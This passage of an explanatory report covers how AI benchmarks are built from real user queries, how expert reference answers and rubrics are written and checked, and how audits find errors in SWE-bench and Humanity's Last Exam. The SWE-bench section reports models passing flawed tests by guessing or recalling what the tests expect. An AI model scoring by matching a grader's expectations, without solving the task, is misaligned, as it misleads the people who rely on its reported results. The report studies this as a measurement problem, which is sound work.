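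Perplexity's own product scored highest, at 70.5%, and the best system from another company scored 59.8%. The two ranked in the same order with two other LLM judges. Perplexity's product may be better at such tasks, but Perplexity also chose which requests to sample and how to reword them, and requests modeled on what works well in its product may suit that product.

### Inventing the whole task

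Koc and colleagues had no individual queries to rewrite for ShellBench, since its tasks started from cluster descriptions. Building a task took six steps:

1. A developer invents a workspace in which the scenario could arise, with files from the user's computer and simulated apps.
2. An automated system checks whether the workspace is realistic.
3. Two annotators separately accept or reject it.
4. The developer turns the workspace into a full task, with a request and a way to grade the result.
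5. A second automated review assesses difficulty and fairness, using attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.
6. Two senior reviewers judge the finished task independently, and both must accept it.

A task that fails more than three times is permanently rejected, which stops developers from resubmitting it until it passes. The reviewers check whether a task is realistic and fair, but no step compares the finished task with the requests in the cluster. "Realistic" therefore means that the task matches the reviewers' idea of what people ask for.

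One of the published tasks shows how much the developers add. A woman named Zainab asks for one place to have dinner that evening. Her 180 files include a saved web page that lists a bistro as open and an email saying that it has closed for a private party. A Thai restaurant has a table available, but at the wrong branch. One guest can't eat shellfish, another can't eat sesame, and Zainab has to be back online by 8:45. The developer also invented the date, June 30, 2026, so that the correct answer doesn't change over time.

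Zainab's request also asks for the exact files behind the decision about budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed all nine criteria. Of the rest, 518 failed only because they didn't name all the required files. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 87% instead of 26%.

The agents did not provide the list of files that the request asked for, but few people looking for a restaurant would ask for one. The requests in 77 of the 100 tasks ask which files the agent used. Developers probably included this so that a grader could check whether an answer is based on the right evidence.

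ShellBench is therefore "based on real requests" only in a fairly weak sense. Its developers took themes from a log in which many people had asked an assistant for similar things, then chose the wording, the difficulty, and traps such as phishing emails and outdated files themselves. Invented material does have advantages, because nobody could publish a real person's inbox as test material, and no model can have seen an invented one in training before its release.

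### What tidy requests leave out

The habits that editors remove may be a large part of what makes real users difficult to help. Yu et al. built WildToolBench, a test of how well models use software tools over several turns of conversation, around three such habits:

- Users combine several jobs in one request, and the model has to work out which steps depend on which. Dana might write "fix the acct number, redo the 3 invoices and tell those customers".
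- Users spread what they want over several messages. If Dana adds "and the same for the bakery's other shop", the model has to remember what "the same" refers to.
- Users switch between tasks, clarifications and small talk, and the model has to notice when "thanks, you're a lifesaver" calls for a reply but no action.

No model scored above 15% on this benchmark. Yu et al. conclude that a model needs to understand users as well as carry out tool calls. Rewriting a conversation as one self-contained message makes the user easier to understand, because it eliminates the second and third habits, and a careful editor will often untangle the first.

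This doesn't mean that 85% of real conversations fail, because the researchers decided how many of these difficulties to put into each task. The results also predate the strongest models of late 2026. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a high score on tidy requests carries over to untidy ones.

### Can generated queries replace real ones?

MiroMind's *MiroEval* allows a rough check of whether a benchmark that uses only the themes of a query log needs the log at all. Of its 100 queries, 65 derive from what people typed during a closed test of the company's research agent. A model wrote these as new queries with a similar mix of topics and complexity, and no original query appears in any form. For the other 35, a model started from current web headlines and a few anonymized examples of real queries.

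On the text-only tasks, 12 of 13 systems scored higher on the headline-based queries than on the user-derived ones, and the average difference across all 13 was 2.8 points. MiroMind attributes the gap to the ambiguity and complexity of real needs, but its rewriting method could also explain it. The company deliberately produced queries at three levels of difficulty, and the hardest contain contradictions or false premises that a system must detect.

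The systems ranked similarly on the two sets, except at the top. MiroMind's own system led on the user-derived queries with 76.0 points, against 74.2 for OpenAI's. On the headline-based queries, OpenAI's system was slightly ahead, with 79.3 points to MiroMind's 79.0.

*Generative Benchmarking*, by Hong, Troynikov and colleagues, compares generated queries directly with real ones. Three of the four researchers work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and would benefit if its customers could test such software without collecting queries. The fourth works at Weights and Biases, which makes tools for AI developers and supplied the data.

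The real queries came from the company's support bot. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,003, and they labeled 693 by hand, looking for a page in the documentation that answered each one. For the generated set, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one query for each of 8,490 documents, giving it a description of the bot's purpose and some real queries as examples. They then measured how often four embedding models put the right document among the first ten search results:

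| Embedding model | Real queries | Generated queries |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 44% | 53% |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 51% | 53% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 55% | 60% |
| voyage-3-large | 67% | 68% |

The four models ranked in the same order on both sets. On a second measure, which also rewards placing the right document near the top of the list, the two weakest models swapped places. Hong and colleagues conclude that generated queries are representative of real ones.

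That conclusion is too strong. Every model did better on the generated queries, so a company relying on them would be too optimistic about its search system. The gaps between models also differ. jina-embeddings-v3 scored seven points higher than text-embedding-3-small on the real queries, but the two tied on the generated ones. The generated queries would have been enough to identify the best of the four models, but they would have been little help in choosing between these two.

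The comparison also left out or gave little weight to the real queries that were probably hardest to imitate. Queries that the clustering algorithm had labeled as noise counted only a tenth as much as a query from a cluster of average size. The researchers excluded 133 of the 693 queries because they found no matching document for them. Any benchmark built this way has the same gap, because a model that writes a question from a document produces one that the document can answer. Such a benchmark can't test whether a support bot declines to answer when the documents don't contain the answer, although about one in five of the labeled queries called for that.

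Generated queries may not be new, either. When the researchers asked Claude to write questions about passages from public datasets, it sometimes reproduced the datasets' own questions word for word, presumably because it had seen them in training. For English Wikipedia passages, about 12% of its questions were identical or nearly identical to existing ones. This is much less likely to happen with a company's own documents.

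The method also needed real queries as examples. When the researchers left out the examples and the description of the bot, the models ranked in a similar order, but their scores were further from those on real queries. A firm with a new product and no customers yet could use generated queries until it has a few hundred real messages to use directly.

The invoicing firm could measure how its rewriting affects scores. For each of its 200 items, it would keep both the editor's version and the customer's original message, with only the personal data removed. It would grade replies to both with the same rubric and accept a sensible clarifying question as a good reply to an unclear message. If a model passed 92% of the edited items and 80% of the originals, the firm should expect a pass rate closer to 80% on messages from customers who write like Dana. If the gap were much larger for one model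 than for another, the firm might choose a different model.

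## How are expert-written answers produced and checked?

The invoicing firm now has 200 edited questions and needs an answer for each. A mistake in a reference answer lowers the scores of models that answer correctly and raises the scores of models that make the same mistake. The firm's support staff know the product well, but they answer partly from memory, leave out steps that seem obvious to them, and sometimes disagree with each other. Benchmark builders therefore give the writers rules and have other people check their answers.

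### How Wix's support experts did it

WixQA has two sets of 200 questions that started with real customers, and Cohen and colleagues used a different procedure for each. For the first set, they took questions from Wix's support channels and had the company's support experts write the answers. The experts had instructions to:

- list the web address of every help article that the answer needs
- give all the information the customer needs to solve the problem, and nothing else
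- copy the wording of the articles as far as possible
- use no knowledge from their own experience that the articles don't contain
- write as they would to a real customer.

Three other experts then read each draft, and a majority had to accept it. Finally, two senior experts reviewed the whole set. Reviewers at both stages removed answers that were inaccurate, unclear or irrelevant.

One customer wrote "I cant access my old email address to change my password" and mentioned a recovery phone number. The reference answer gives 11 steps for getting back into the account with a code sent by text message. It adds 11 more for replacing the old email address, which the customer hadn't asked about but would probably have needed soon. In this set, the median question is 19 tokens long and the median answer is 172.

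The second set came from chats between customers and Wix's support chatbot. A language model condensed each chat into one question and one short answer, with a median of 50 tokens. Software removed requests for a human agent, ambiguous questions and questions that the help articles couldn't answer. Three experts then discarded pairs in which the answer didn't fit the question. Annotators followed the instructions in the remaining pairs step by step to see whether they solved the customer's problem.

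Both sets rely on the published snapshot of Wix's help articles. Each answer comes with the articles it draws on, so anyone can compare the answer with its sources, and developers can test whether a search system finds the right pages. About 27% of the answers in the first set need more than one article, compared with 14% in the second.

The rule against using personal experience makes answers easy to check, but an expert who copies a faulty help page will produce a faulty answer. Reviewers who compare the answer with the page will approve it. Someone who follows the steps in the product will notice the error, but Cohen and colleagues describe this kind of test only for the second set. The rule also excludes the unofficial workarounds that experienced support staff know.

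Cohen and colleagues don't report how many answers the reviewers removed or how often the three voters agreed, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed.

### What each kind of review catches

Builders can combine several kinds of review, and each has its blind spots:

| Review design | What it catches well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert reads the answer | Missing steps, unclear wording, obvious errors | Errors that sound plausible |
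| Someone carries out the answer's steps | Steps that don't work, errors in the help pages | Warnings and exceptions that this case didn't need |
| Another expert answers the question without seeing the first answer | Ambiguous questions, plausible but wrong answers | Errors that both experts make |
| A third expert settles disagreements | One reviewer's slips | Questions with two good answers |
| Builders discard disputed questions | Vague and contested questions | Nothing in what remains, but hard cases disappear |
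| Different people write the answer and the rubric | Criteria that fit only one way of answering | Flaws in the question itself |

When several people read the same answer, the acceptance rule matters as much as the number of readers. Suppose each reviewer overlooks 40% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 8% of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent (the figures are invented):

| Rule | Wrong answers that get through | Good answers that are lost |
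|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 8% |
| Two of three must accept | 35% | 2% |
| All three must accept | 6% | 22% |

A majority vote like Wix's mainly protects good answers from one overly strict reviewer. It removes only slightly more errors than a single reviewer would, so the later check by senior experts matters more than it may seem. Requiring all three reviewers to accept an answer is much stricter, but it only makes sense if the writers can repair rejected answers. Otherwise, a fifth of the good ones are lost.

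Reading an answer is also a weak test because a confident explanation tends to persuade the reader. GPQA, a multiple-choice science test from 2023, popularized a stronger method, in which other experts in the same field attempted each question before seeing the writer's answer. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares models with GPQA's experts, whose score it gives as 70%. For the remaining 30%, someone has to find out whether the expert made a mistake or the question was flawed, so this kind of review takes much more work than a second reading.

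Microsoft used a version of blind re-answering for part of a benchmark on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. One expert wrote a question and an ideal answer, and a second expert answered the question independently, then merged the two answers (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026, *Office Comprehension Benchmark*). The merged answer is probably more complete than what either expert would have written alone, but this sets a high standard for anyone graded against it. The second expert is also not a neutral judge of the points on which the two differed.

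For simpler questions about what a file contains, two annotators separately checked each answer and marked the table cell, image or passage that supported it. If they disagreed, a third annotator decided. Shaik and colleagues discarded questions when annotators couldn't reliably find the evidence. Asking reviewers to mark the evidence makes it harder for them to approve an answer just because it sounds right.

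In FrontierScience, OpenAI's benchmark of difficult science problems, writers and reviewers discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they couldn't agree on. Olympiad-style problems had at least one independent review, and open-ended research problems had at least two. Experts then checked the whole set again. Discussion lets a writer correct a reviewer who has misunderstood the problem, but a persuasive writer can also talk a reviewer out of a valid objection.

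Agreement reached by revising a shared draft is weaker evidence than agreement between people who judged separately. In *ClinAlign* (2026), a project that collects physicians' judgments to train medical models, three physicians each chose the better of two replies. They were unanimous in 55.2% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A language model then drafted a rubric for each case, one physician suggested revisions, and another audited them. Both had to approve the rubric, which took 1.34 rounds on average. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but physicians who often disagreed about which reply was better had little trouble approving a list of what a good reply should contain.

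Discarding disputed questions is the easiest way to get an answer key that experts agree on, but it changes what the benchmark covers. If two of the firm's support employees disagree about whether Dana should cancel her three invoices or send corrections, customers probably get inconsistent advice too. A benchmark without such questions can't show which model handles them best.

### Who writes the rubric?

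People who have just written an answer tend to think everything in it is essential. If the firm's expert suggested that Dana phone her three customers, the rubric may end up including "advises phoning the customers", even though an email would work just as well.

Shaik and colleagues had experts write rubrics in three ways. Some experts broke the finished answer into separate claims. Others worked independently of the answer and listed what any correct reply should show. For questions on supply chains, manufacturing and accounting, experts from one organization wrote the question and answer, and experts from another wrote the rubric. Shaik and colleagues used all three approaches so that the benchmark wouldn't depend on the quirks of any one.

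They found that experts produced good answers fairly reliably but needed several attempts to produce good criteria. Common faults included:

- two criteria that make the same point, so that a reply gains or loses twice for one thing
- one criterion that contains two claims, so that a reply with only one of them can't get a fair verdict
- a criterion that makes sense only next to the original answer, such as "States downloads should be blocked", which doesn't specify which downloads or on which devices
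- a criterion so broad that a superficial reply meets it
- a criterion about the form of the reply, such as whether it starts with an introductory paragraph.

A language model flagged possible faults, and an expert decided whether to keep, rewrite, split, merge or delete each criterion. An independent reviewer then repeated the check. Most rubrics needed two or three rounds. These checks were necessary because the LLM judges that graded the replies had no access to the source files. They assessed only whether a reply contained each claim in the rubric, so they couldn't detect false claims.

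### AISE-Bench and the meaning of 0.66

Some projects save effort by having a model write the first draft. For *AISE-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from questions that people had typed into AMiner, a search engine for academic papers and researchers. An AI agent planned and ran the searches, then drafted an answer with links. Annotators reviewed the plan and the answer and corrected them, or built their own if the agent had failed. At least one domain expert then reviewed each result and explained any faults in writing so that annotators could try again.

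The team annotated over 6,000 candidates and completed more than 4,000 reviews, but only 1,133 questions with answers passed. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low pass rate to how many parts had to be right, including the search steps, their settings, the answer and the citations. Two reviewers checked 250 of the 1,133, and the 150 questions in the main experiments come from these 250.

An annotator who starts from a model's draft and finds nothing wrong with it will leave it as it is, even if she would have written something quite different herself. The reference answers may therefore resemble the drafting model's style and choice of facts, which could favor that model or related models in the benchmark's scores.

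On 356 samples with complex answers, reviewers reached an "inter-reviewer agreement of 0.6608", which Zhang and colleagues consider reliable. They don't name the statistic, so the figure could mean that reviewers gave the same verdict 66% of the time, or it could be corrected for chance agreement. The two interpretations would lead to very different conclusions.

The most common measure of the second kind for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa, which Ma and colleagues used for their subject labels (zero means chance-level agreement and one means full agreement). Suppose two of the invoicing firm's experts each accept or reject the same 200 draft answers:

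| | Expert B accepts | Expert B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A accepts | 150 | 15 |
| Expert A rejects | 15 | 20 |

They agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%. But each expert accepts 165 answers, or 82.5%, so they would often agree even if they ignored the content. Two people who accept 82.5% of answers at random will both accept 0.825 × 0.825 = 68.1% of them and both reject 0.175 × 0.175 = 3.1%, which makes 71.1% agreement by chance. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the experts actually covered:

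κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance.

The lower number better reflects whether the experts can identify bad answers, which is what the firm needs to know. Expert B accepted 15 of the 35 answers that expert A rejected, so the firm would have kept those 15 if expert B had reviewed the set alone.

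Kappa also depends on how many answers are good. If the experts had both accepted 85 answers, both rejected 85 and disagreed on the other 30, with each expert accepting 15 of those, they would still have agreed 85% of the time, but kappa would be 0.70. Kappas from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare without knowing how often the reviewers rejected answers.

AISE-Bench's agreement figure of 0.6608 is probably a kappa or a similar measure. If it is a kappa, the reviewers agreed well by the usual standards. If it is raw agreement and the reviewers accepted about half of the samples, it corresponds to a kappa of only 0.32. It can't be the simple share of the 356 samples on which two reviewers agreed, because agreement on 235 samples would give 0.6601 and agreement on 236 would give 0.6629. However, an average over several judgments per sample could also produce 0.6608.

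Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, are much clearer about what they measured. They work for Redpine, which sells AI systems access to scientific papers. Three biomedical experts judged whether models' replies contained the claims that the answer key required. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.48. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two people, was 0.53 for whether a reply stated a claim, below the 0.80 that the researchers had decided beforehand they needed. The researchers therefore didn't declare their LLM judge adequate, although it agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other.

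Agreement between experts can't show that an answer is right. Suppose both of the firm's experts learned the product before an update that lets customers correct an invoice after sending it. They will both approve the advice to cancel Dana's three invoices, and their shared error will raise their kappa. Reviewers with the same training, employer and help pages are especially likely to share errors, so a second reviewer from the same support team provides less protection than an independent one would. The firm could have someone from product development check some of the answers, and could try the instructions in a test account.

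### Questions with more than one good answer

The question "How do I get a customer to pay a late invoice?" has several good answers. One expert might recommend a polite reminder, another an automatic late fee, and a third a phone call. If the reminder is the benchmark's only reference answer, a model that suggests a phone call may get a low score.

Such comparisons can be harsh. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated ten models' replies to 62 questions from 1 to 5 by how faithfully each reply matched an expert reference answer. Eight of the models, including ChatGPT, averaged only 1.8 to 1.9. The researchers note that a reply may differ from the reference and still be valid. If the firm used this kind of rating, it could not tell whether a low score meant bad advice or a different approach.

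The simplest solution is to avoid such questions, as Perplexity did by keeping only *DRACO* tasks on which experts would agree. Sometimes a small change to the answer is enough. Shaik and colleagues accept a range for many calculated figures, such as $400 million to $440 million when the expert's result was $420 million.

Open questions can have many good answers, so a builder can specify what those answers must have in common. The answer key that Dorm and Vesterbacka use lists two to four required claims, the patients and settings they apply to, and how strong the evidence is. Where possible, it also lists one tempting mistake that makes an answer wrong. For a question about frailty and strokes in certain heart patients, a good answer has to mention that frailer patients have more strokes, but an answer is wrong if it gives doctors the dangerous advice to adjust blood thinners according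 to frailty.

A language model wrote these keys from published papers, and the experts only reviewed them. Of 180 questions, they left 125 unchanged, reworded 40, edited the key for 14 and dropped one. Some of the 125 may be questions that an expert wanted to change, because the researchers rejected edits that failed an automatic test. For example, an edit to a key failed if it let a model without access to any papers score much higher. The test helps keep the benchmark difficult, but it can also block a correct edit.

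Writers' rules can also determine which of two reasonable answers counts as good. One AMiner user asked about research on the history of missile guidance systems. The reference answer in AISE-Bench mostly covers modern theory and includes a caveat that the papers found offer little historical detail. One tested system wrote a history, beginning in Germany during the Second World War, but cited no academic sources. Zhang and colleagues treat this reply as a failure. A student who needs citations would agree, but someone who was just curious might not.

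### Reference answers or rubrics?

A reference answer is quicker to write than a rubric, and a colleague can test it by following its steps. It works well when there is essentially one correct procedure, as with most help desk questions. However, the builder must also choose a method for comparing models' replies with the reference answer, and this choice can reverse the models' ranking.

Cohen and colleagues scored four models against the expert-written WixQA answers. With the better of two search methods, Gemini 2.0 Flash shared the most words with the reference answers (an F1 score of 0.43) and GPT-4o the fewest (0.37). But when an LLM judge assessed whether the replies contained the essential facts, GPT-4o scored highest (0.85) and Gemini 2.0 Flash lowest (0.76). Wix's experts had copied the help articles closely, so a model that also copies will share many of their words, whether or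 not it picks the right facts.

A rubric requires experts to decide in advance which facts matter and how much. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese-language benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 realistic health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. As in *DRACO*, criteria can carry negative points. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, about 30% of the criteria described things a reply should avoid.

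Benchmark builders design and score rubrics differently. ClinConsensus gives every case exactly 30 criteria and awards no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten. FrontierScience grades each research problem on a ten-point rubric and counts seven points as a success. Experts also differ in how severely they weight criteria, so Shaik and colleagues based the Office benchmark's main score on unweighted criteria, although they had collected weights.

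Even with detailed criteria, experts often disagree about whether a reply meets them. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians. Physicians judging the same reply by the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Because 77% of verdicts were positive, they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.36 if we treat every case as having two judges.

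Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so unusually strict or lenient physicians accounted for little of it. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the particular combination of conversation, reply and criterion, or from chance. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones.

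Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that builders can influence. When the conversation lacked important context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were more than twice as high. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. This supports adding detail to questions, although the effect accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Adding detail also conflicts with the aim of keeping users' wording, since real patients may forget to mention their other medicines.

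The newest version of HealthBench, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a benchmark built from real use. It covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, such as consultations, documentation and research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and in about a third of them they deliberately tried to make the model fail. Three or more physicians wrote each rubric and settled disagreements about it over three phases. OpenAI selected 525 of 15,079 candidates, including about 3.5 times as many difficult ones as a random draw would have.

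OpenAI still uses both versions of HealthBench. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks from November, includes only the newer one in its score. The researchers tested eight models on the original and found their scores too close together to be useful.

OpenAI also had physicians answer the HealthBench Professional tasks, with unlimited time and web access. They scored 43.7, and the best AI system at launch scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The physicians' answers earned less than half of the points even though physicians wrote the rubrics, perhaps partly because a rubric by several experts includes everything any of them considers important, while a doctor writes a shorter reply.

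But the models' lead is probably not just a product of the rubrics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate comparison in which a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's higher than those written by other physicians on every criterion, including accuracy and communication.

The invoicing firm can use different formats across its 200 questions. For "where do I change my logo?", a reference answer is enough. For Dana's question, the expert could write the reference answer first, have a colleague test it, and ask a third person to list what any good reply must contain. The firm can then use the list for grading, and check that the list is fair by grading the tested answer against it. If that answer doesn't get full marks, either the answer or the list needs work.

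### Answers that expire

An answer that passes every review can be wrong six months later if the product changes. About 32% of the articles in Wix's snapshot, or some 2,000, describe features the company doesn't offer yet. When Wix adds one of these features, any answer saying it isn't available becomes false.

Publishing a snapshot keeps the benchmark consistent, because models search the same frozen articles that the experts used. But the score then measures how well a model would have served customers on the day of the snapshot. The snapshot is also unfair to a model with live web access, which may find the current instructions and lose points for repeating them.

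Stating a date in the question helps with matters of public record, such as tax rates or medical guidelines. It doesn't help much with software, because customers need instructions that match the current menus.

Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. LiveMedBench collects new medical cases every week, mainly so that models can't have seen them in training. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), LiveMedBench grades replies with automatically generated rubrics. This saves a lot of time, but experts no longer decide what a good answer contains.

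A help desk can instead update its answers as they go out of date. If the firm's experts record which articles each answer depends on, as Wix's did, a program can flag the answer whenever someone edits one of those articles. If 10% of the articles change in a year, an answer that relies on one article has a 10% chance of needing review, and one that relies on two has a 19% chance. For 200 questions, that's a few dozen answers a year. The firm should also record when it changed each answer, since a model's score may change just because the answer key did.

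## How many errors survive the checks, and what do they do to the scores?

Some of the invoicing firm's 200 reference answers will be wrong even after all these reviews. To find out how many, someone has to audit the benchmark after its builders have approved it. The most thorough published audits cover benchmarks of coding tasks and difficult science questions, none of which were built from a query log.

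The results for public benchmarks still matter for the firm, because the builders of those benchmarks used the same kinds of review that help desks use, often with better-qualified reviewers. The firm's questions are easier, so its error rate may be lower. But the firm won't have outsiders checking its answers and reporting errors, as public benchmarks can.

### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench consists of problems that users and developers of open-source software reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A model gets the report and the code and has to fix the problem. A program then runs the tests that came with the developers' fix, so these tests serve as a reference answer. In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and three engineers independently checked each one. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified.

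OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 of the 500. These were the tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One test loads a function called "get_annotation", a name the original developers happened to choose. A correct fix that uses any other name fails.
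- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The engineers looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% isn't the error rate of the whole benchmark. But they found errors in 82 tasks, and that is 16% of the 500 even if the other 362 are all fine.

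OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. They counted 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers per task reviewed the flagged tasks separately and counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is a narrower category, because a task can also be broken by being too easy to pass.

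Models appear to pass many broken tasks. The best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%). If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of the tests accept incomplete fixes, and a model may also guess or remember what the tests expect.

Of the audited benchmarks, these two are the most like benchmarks built from user queries. OpenAI points out that people wrote the reports and tests to work with each other, often over long discussions, and not to define a self-contained task. Dana's message about her old account number wasn't written to define one either. When such material is turned into a test item, the question may not match what the grader expects.

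### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a pre-release audit of HLE, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in many subjects. Experts from leading American universities reviewed a sample of 200 questions, and the question writers could respond to objections. The benchmark's makers then removed or revised questions with problems like those the reviewers found, and repeated the audit on another 200. They estimated that experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the public questions.

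In a later check of questions on biology, chemistry and health, about 18% were counted as disputed. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough. FutureHouse, a research lab, had estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong. Part of the difference between such figures therefore comes from the rule for deciding which questions to count.

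In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders don't use, so we can't conclude from these counts that three quarters of the questions were wrong.

Judging by the scores, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a faulty text or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%, on the text-only questions whose text or answer the researchers changed, and by 10 points on all text-only questions. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%.

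After these corrections, the seven models in the results table kept the same order on the full set, except that two tied models moved slightly apart. But Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

### When the model was right and the expert was wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. Many contributors changed some of the parameters in a calculation from one of their own recent papers, so they were solving a variant of a problem they knew better than almost anyone else. Wherever possible, models had to compute a number, to avoid disputes about notation.

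Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were at first marked wrong, but a check with the contributors found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the contributors corrected these, every one of those answers was right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, so the answer key now accepts every convention the models chose.

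A second reader from the same field would probably have missed some of these errors, since the contributors had missed them. They were found because a model at least as good as the contributors at the calculations gave a different answer.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol and related cases from six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of HLE. They attributed 194 to flawed questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model.

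### Why hard benchmarks collect errors

Error rates can exceed 15% even after several experts have approved the questions, partly because many builders keep only questions that models get wrong, which raises the share of flawed questions. For FrontierScience, OpenAI discarded or changed draft questions that its own models answered correctly. Wang and colleagues expect this to make the benchmark unfairly hard for those models.

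Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the builders drop every question where a strong model's answer matches the reference. If the model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, the builders drop 760 of them and keep 190. They also keep all 50 flawed questions, because the model's answers don't match the wrong references. This filtering raises the share of flawed questions from 5% to 21%.

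The same can happen to a benchmark built from user queries if its builders test draft items on models and keep those the models fail. Choosing hard queries before anyone has written an answer, as Perplexity did for *DRACO*, doesn't have this effect.

### How five wrong answers can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, five of which have wrong reference answers. Model A answers every question correctly. Model B makes the same five mistakes as the expert who wrote the answers, and gets 93 of the other 95 right.

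| | Matches on the 95 sound items | Matches on the 5 wrong ones | Benchmark score | Truly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Model B | 93 | 5 | 98 | 93 |

B scores three points higher than A on the benchmark, though A is seven points better. This is because B gains five points from mistakes it shares with the benchmark and loses only two on the sound items. If it shared only two of the five mistakes, the models would tie.

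Wrong reference answers that no model gives do much less harm to a ranking. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong in this way, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 85.5%, and one with 80% scores 76%. Both scores are too low and the gap is slightly too small, but the order is right. This may be why the ranking on HLE held up so well.

A model is unlikely to make the same mistake as an expert by chance, except on multiple-choice questions. When both make the same mistake, it usually has a common cause. If the invoicing firm's expert copies an outdated help page, a model that has learned from that page will repeat the mistake and be marked correct, while a model that knows the current version will be marked wrong. AI-drafted reference answers, like those in AISE-Bench, carry the same risk. Some of the physicists behind TheoPhysEval also used AI tools to solve their own problems.

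In SWE-bench Verified, public information about the software helped models pass flawed tests. OpenAI describes a task whose tests require a setting called "edit_only", which the task doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. A model that hadn't seen the release notes could write an equally good fix and fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve, and other developers' models could also recite original fixes. Higher scores therefore partly reflected what a model had seen in training.

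### Letting models look for errors

Strong models now make it much cheaper to find errors, because experts only need to review the items on which models and the answer key disagree. The invoicing firm could do it as follows:

1. Have several strong models from different companies answer each question a few times, without seeing the reference answer.
2. Flag the items where most of the models agree with each other but not with the reference answer. Also flag items where their answers are scattered, since the question may be ambiguous.
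3. Give each flagged item to an expert who had no part in writing or reviewing it, with both answers in random order and no indication of where they came from.
4. Have the expert say which answer is right, or whether both or neither are. Then correct the item, rewrite it or drop it.

Even a crude check can find errors in an answer key. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of models on statistics exams, researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answers in the official key to a 28-question high school exam. Most other questions with very low scores were just difficult, or depended on an image or on another question.

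Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each HLE question, with eight attempts in total or per model, and had experts recheck questions where the models disagreed with the answer key. They did not treat agreement among models as proof of a correct answer. Models are trained on much of the same text, so they can make the same mistake, and their training data may cover the firm's product only through an old version of its website.

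They also compared models' stated confidence on faulty questions before and after the repairs. Average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Unusually low confidence could therefore help the firm find unclear questions, although the differences are too small to show whether any single question is unclear.

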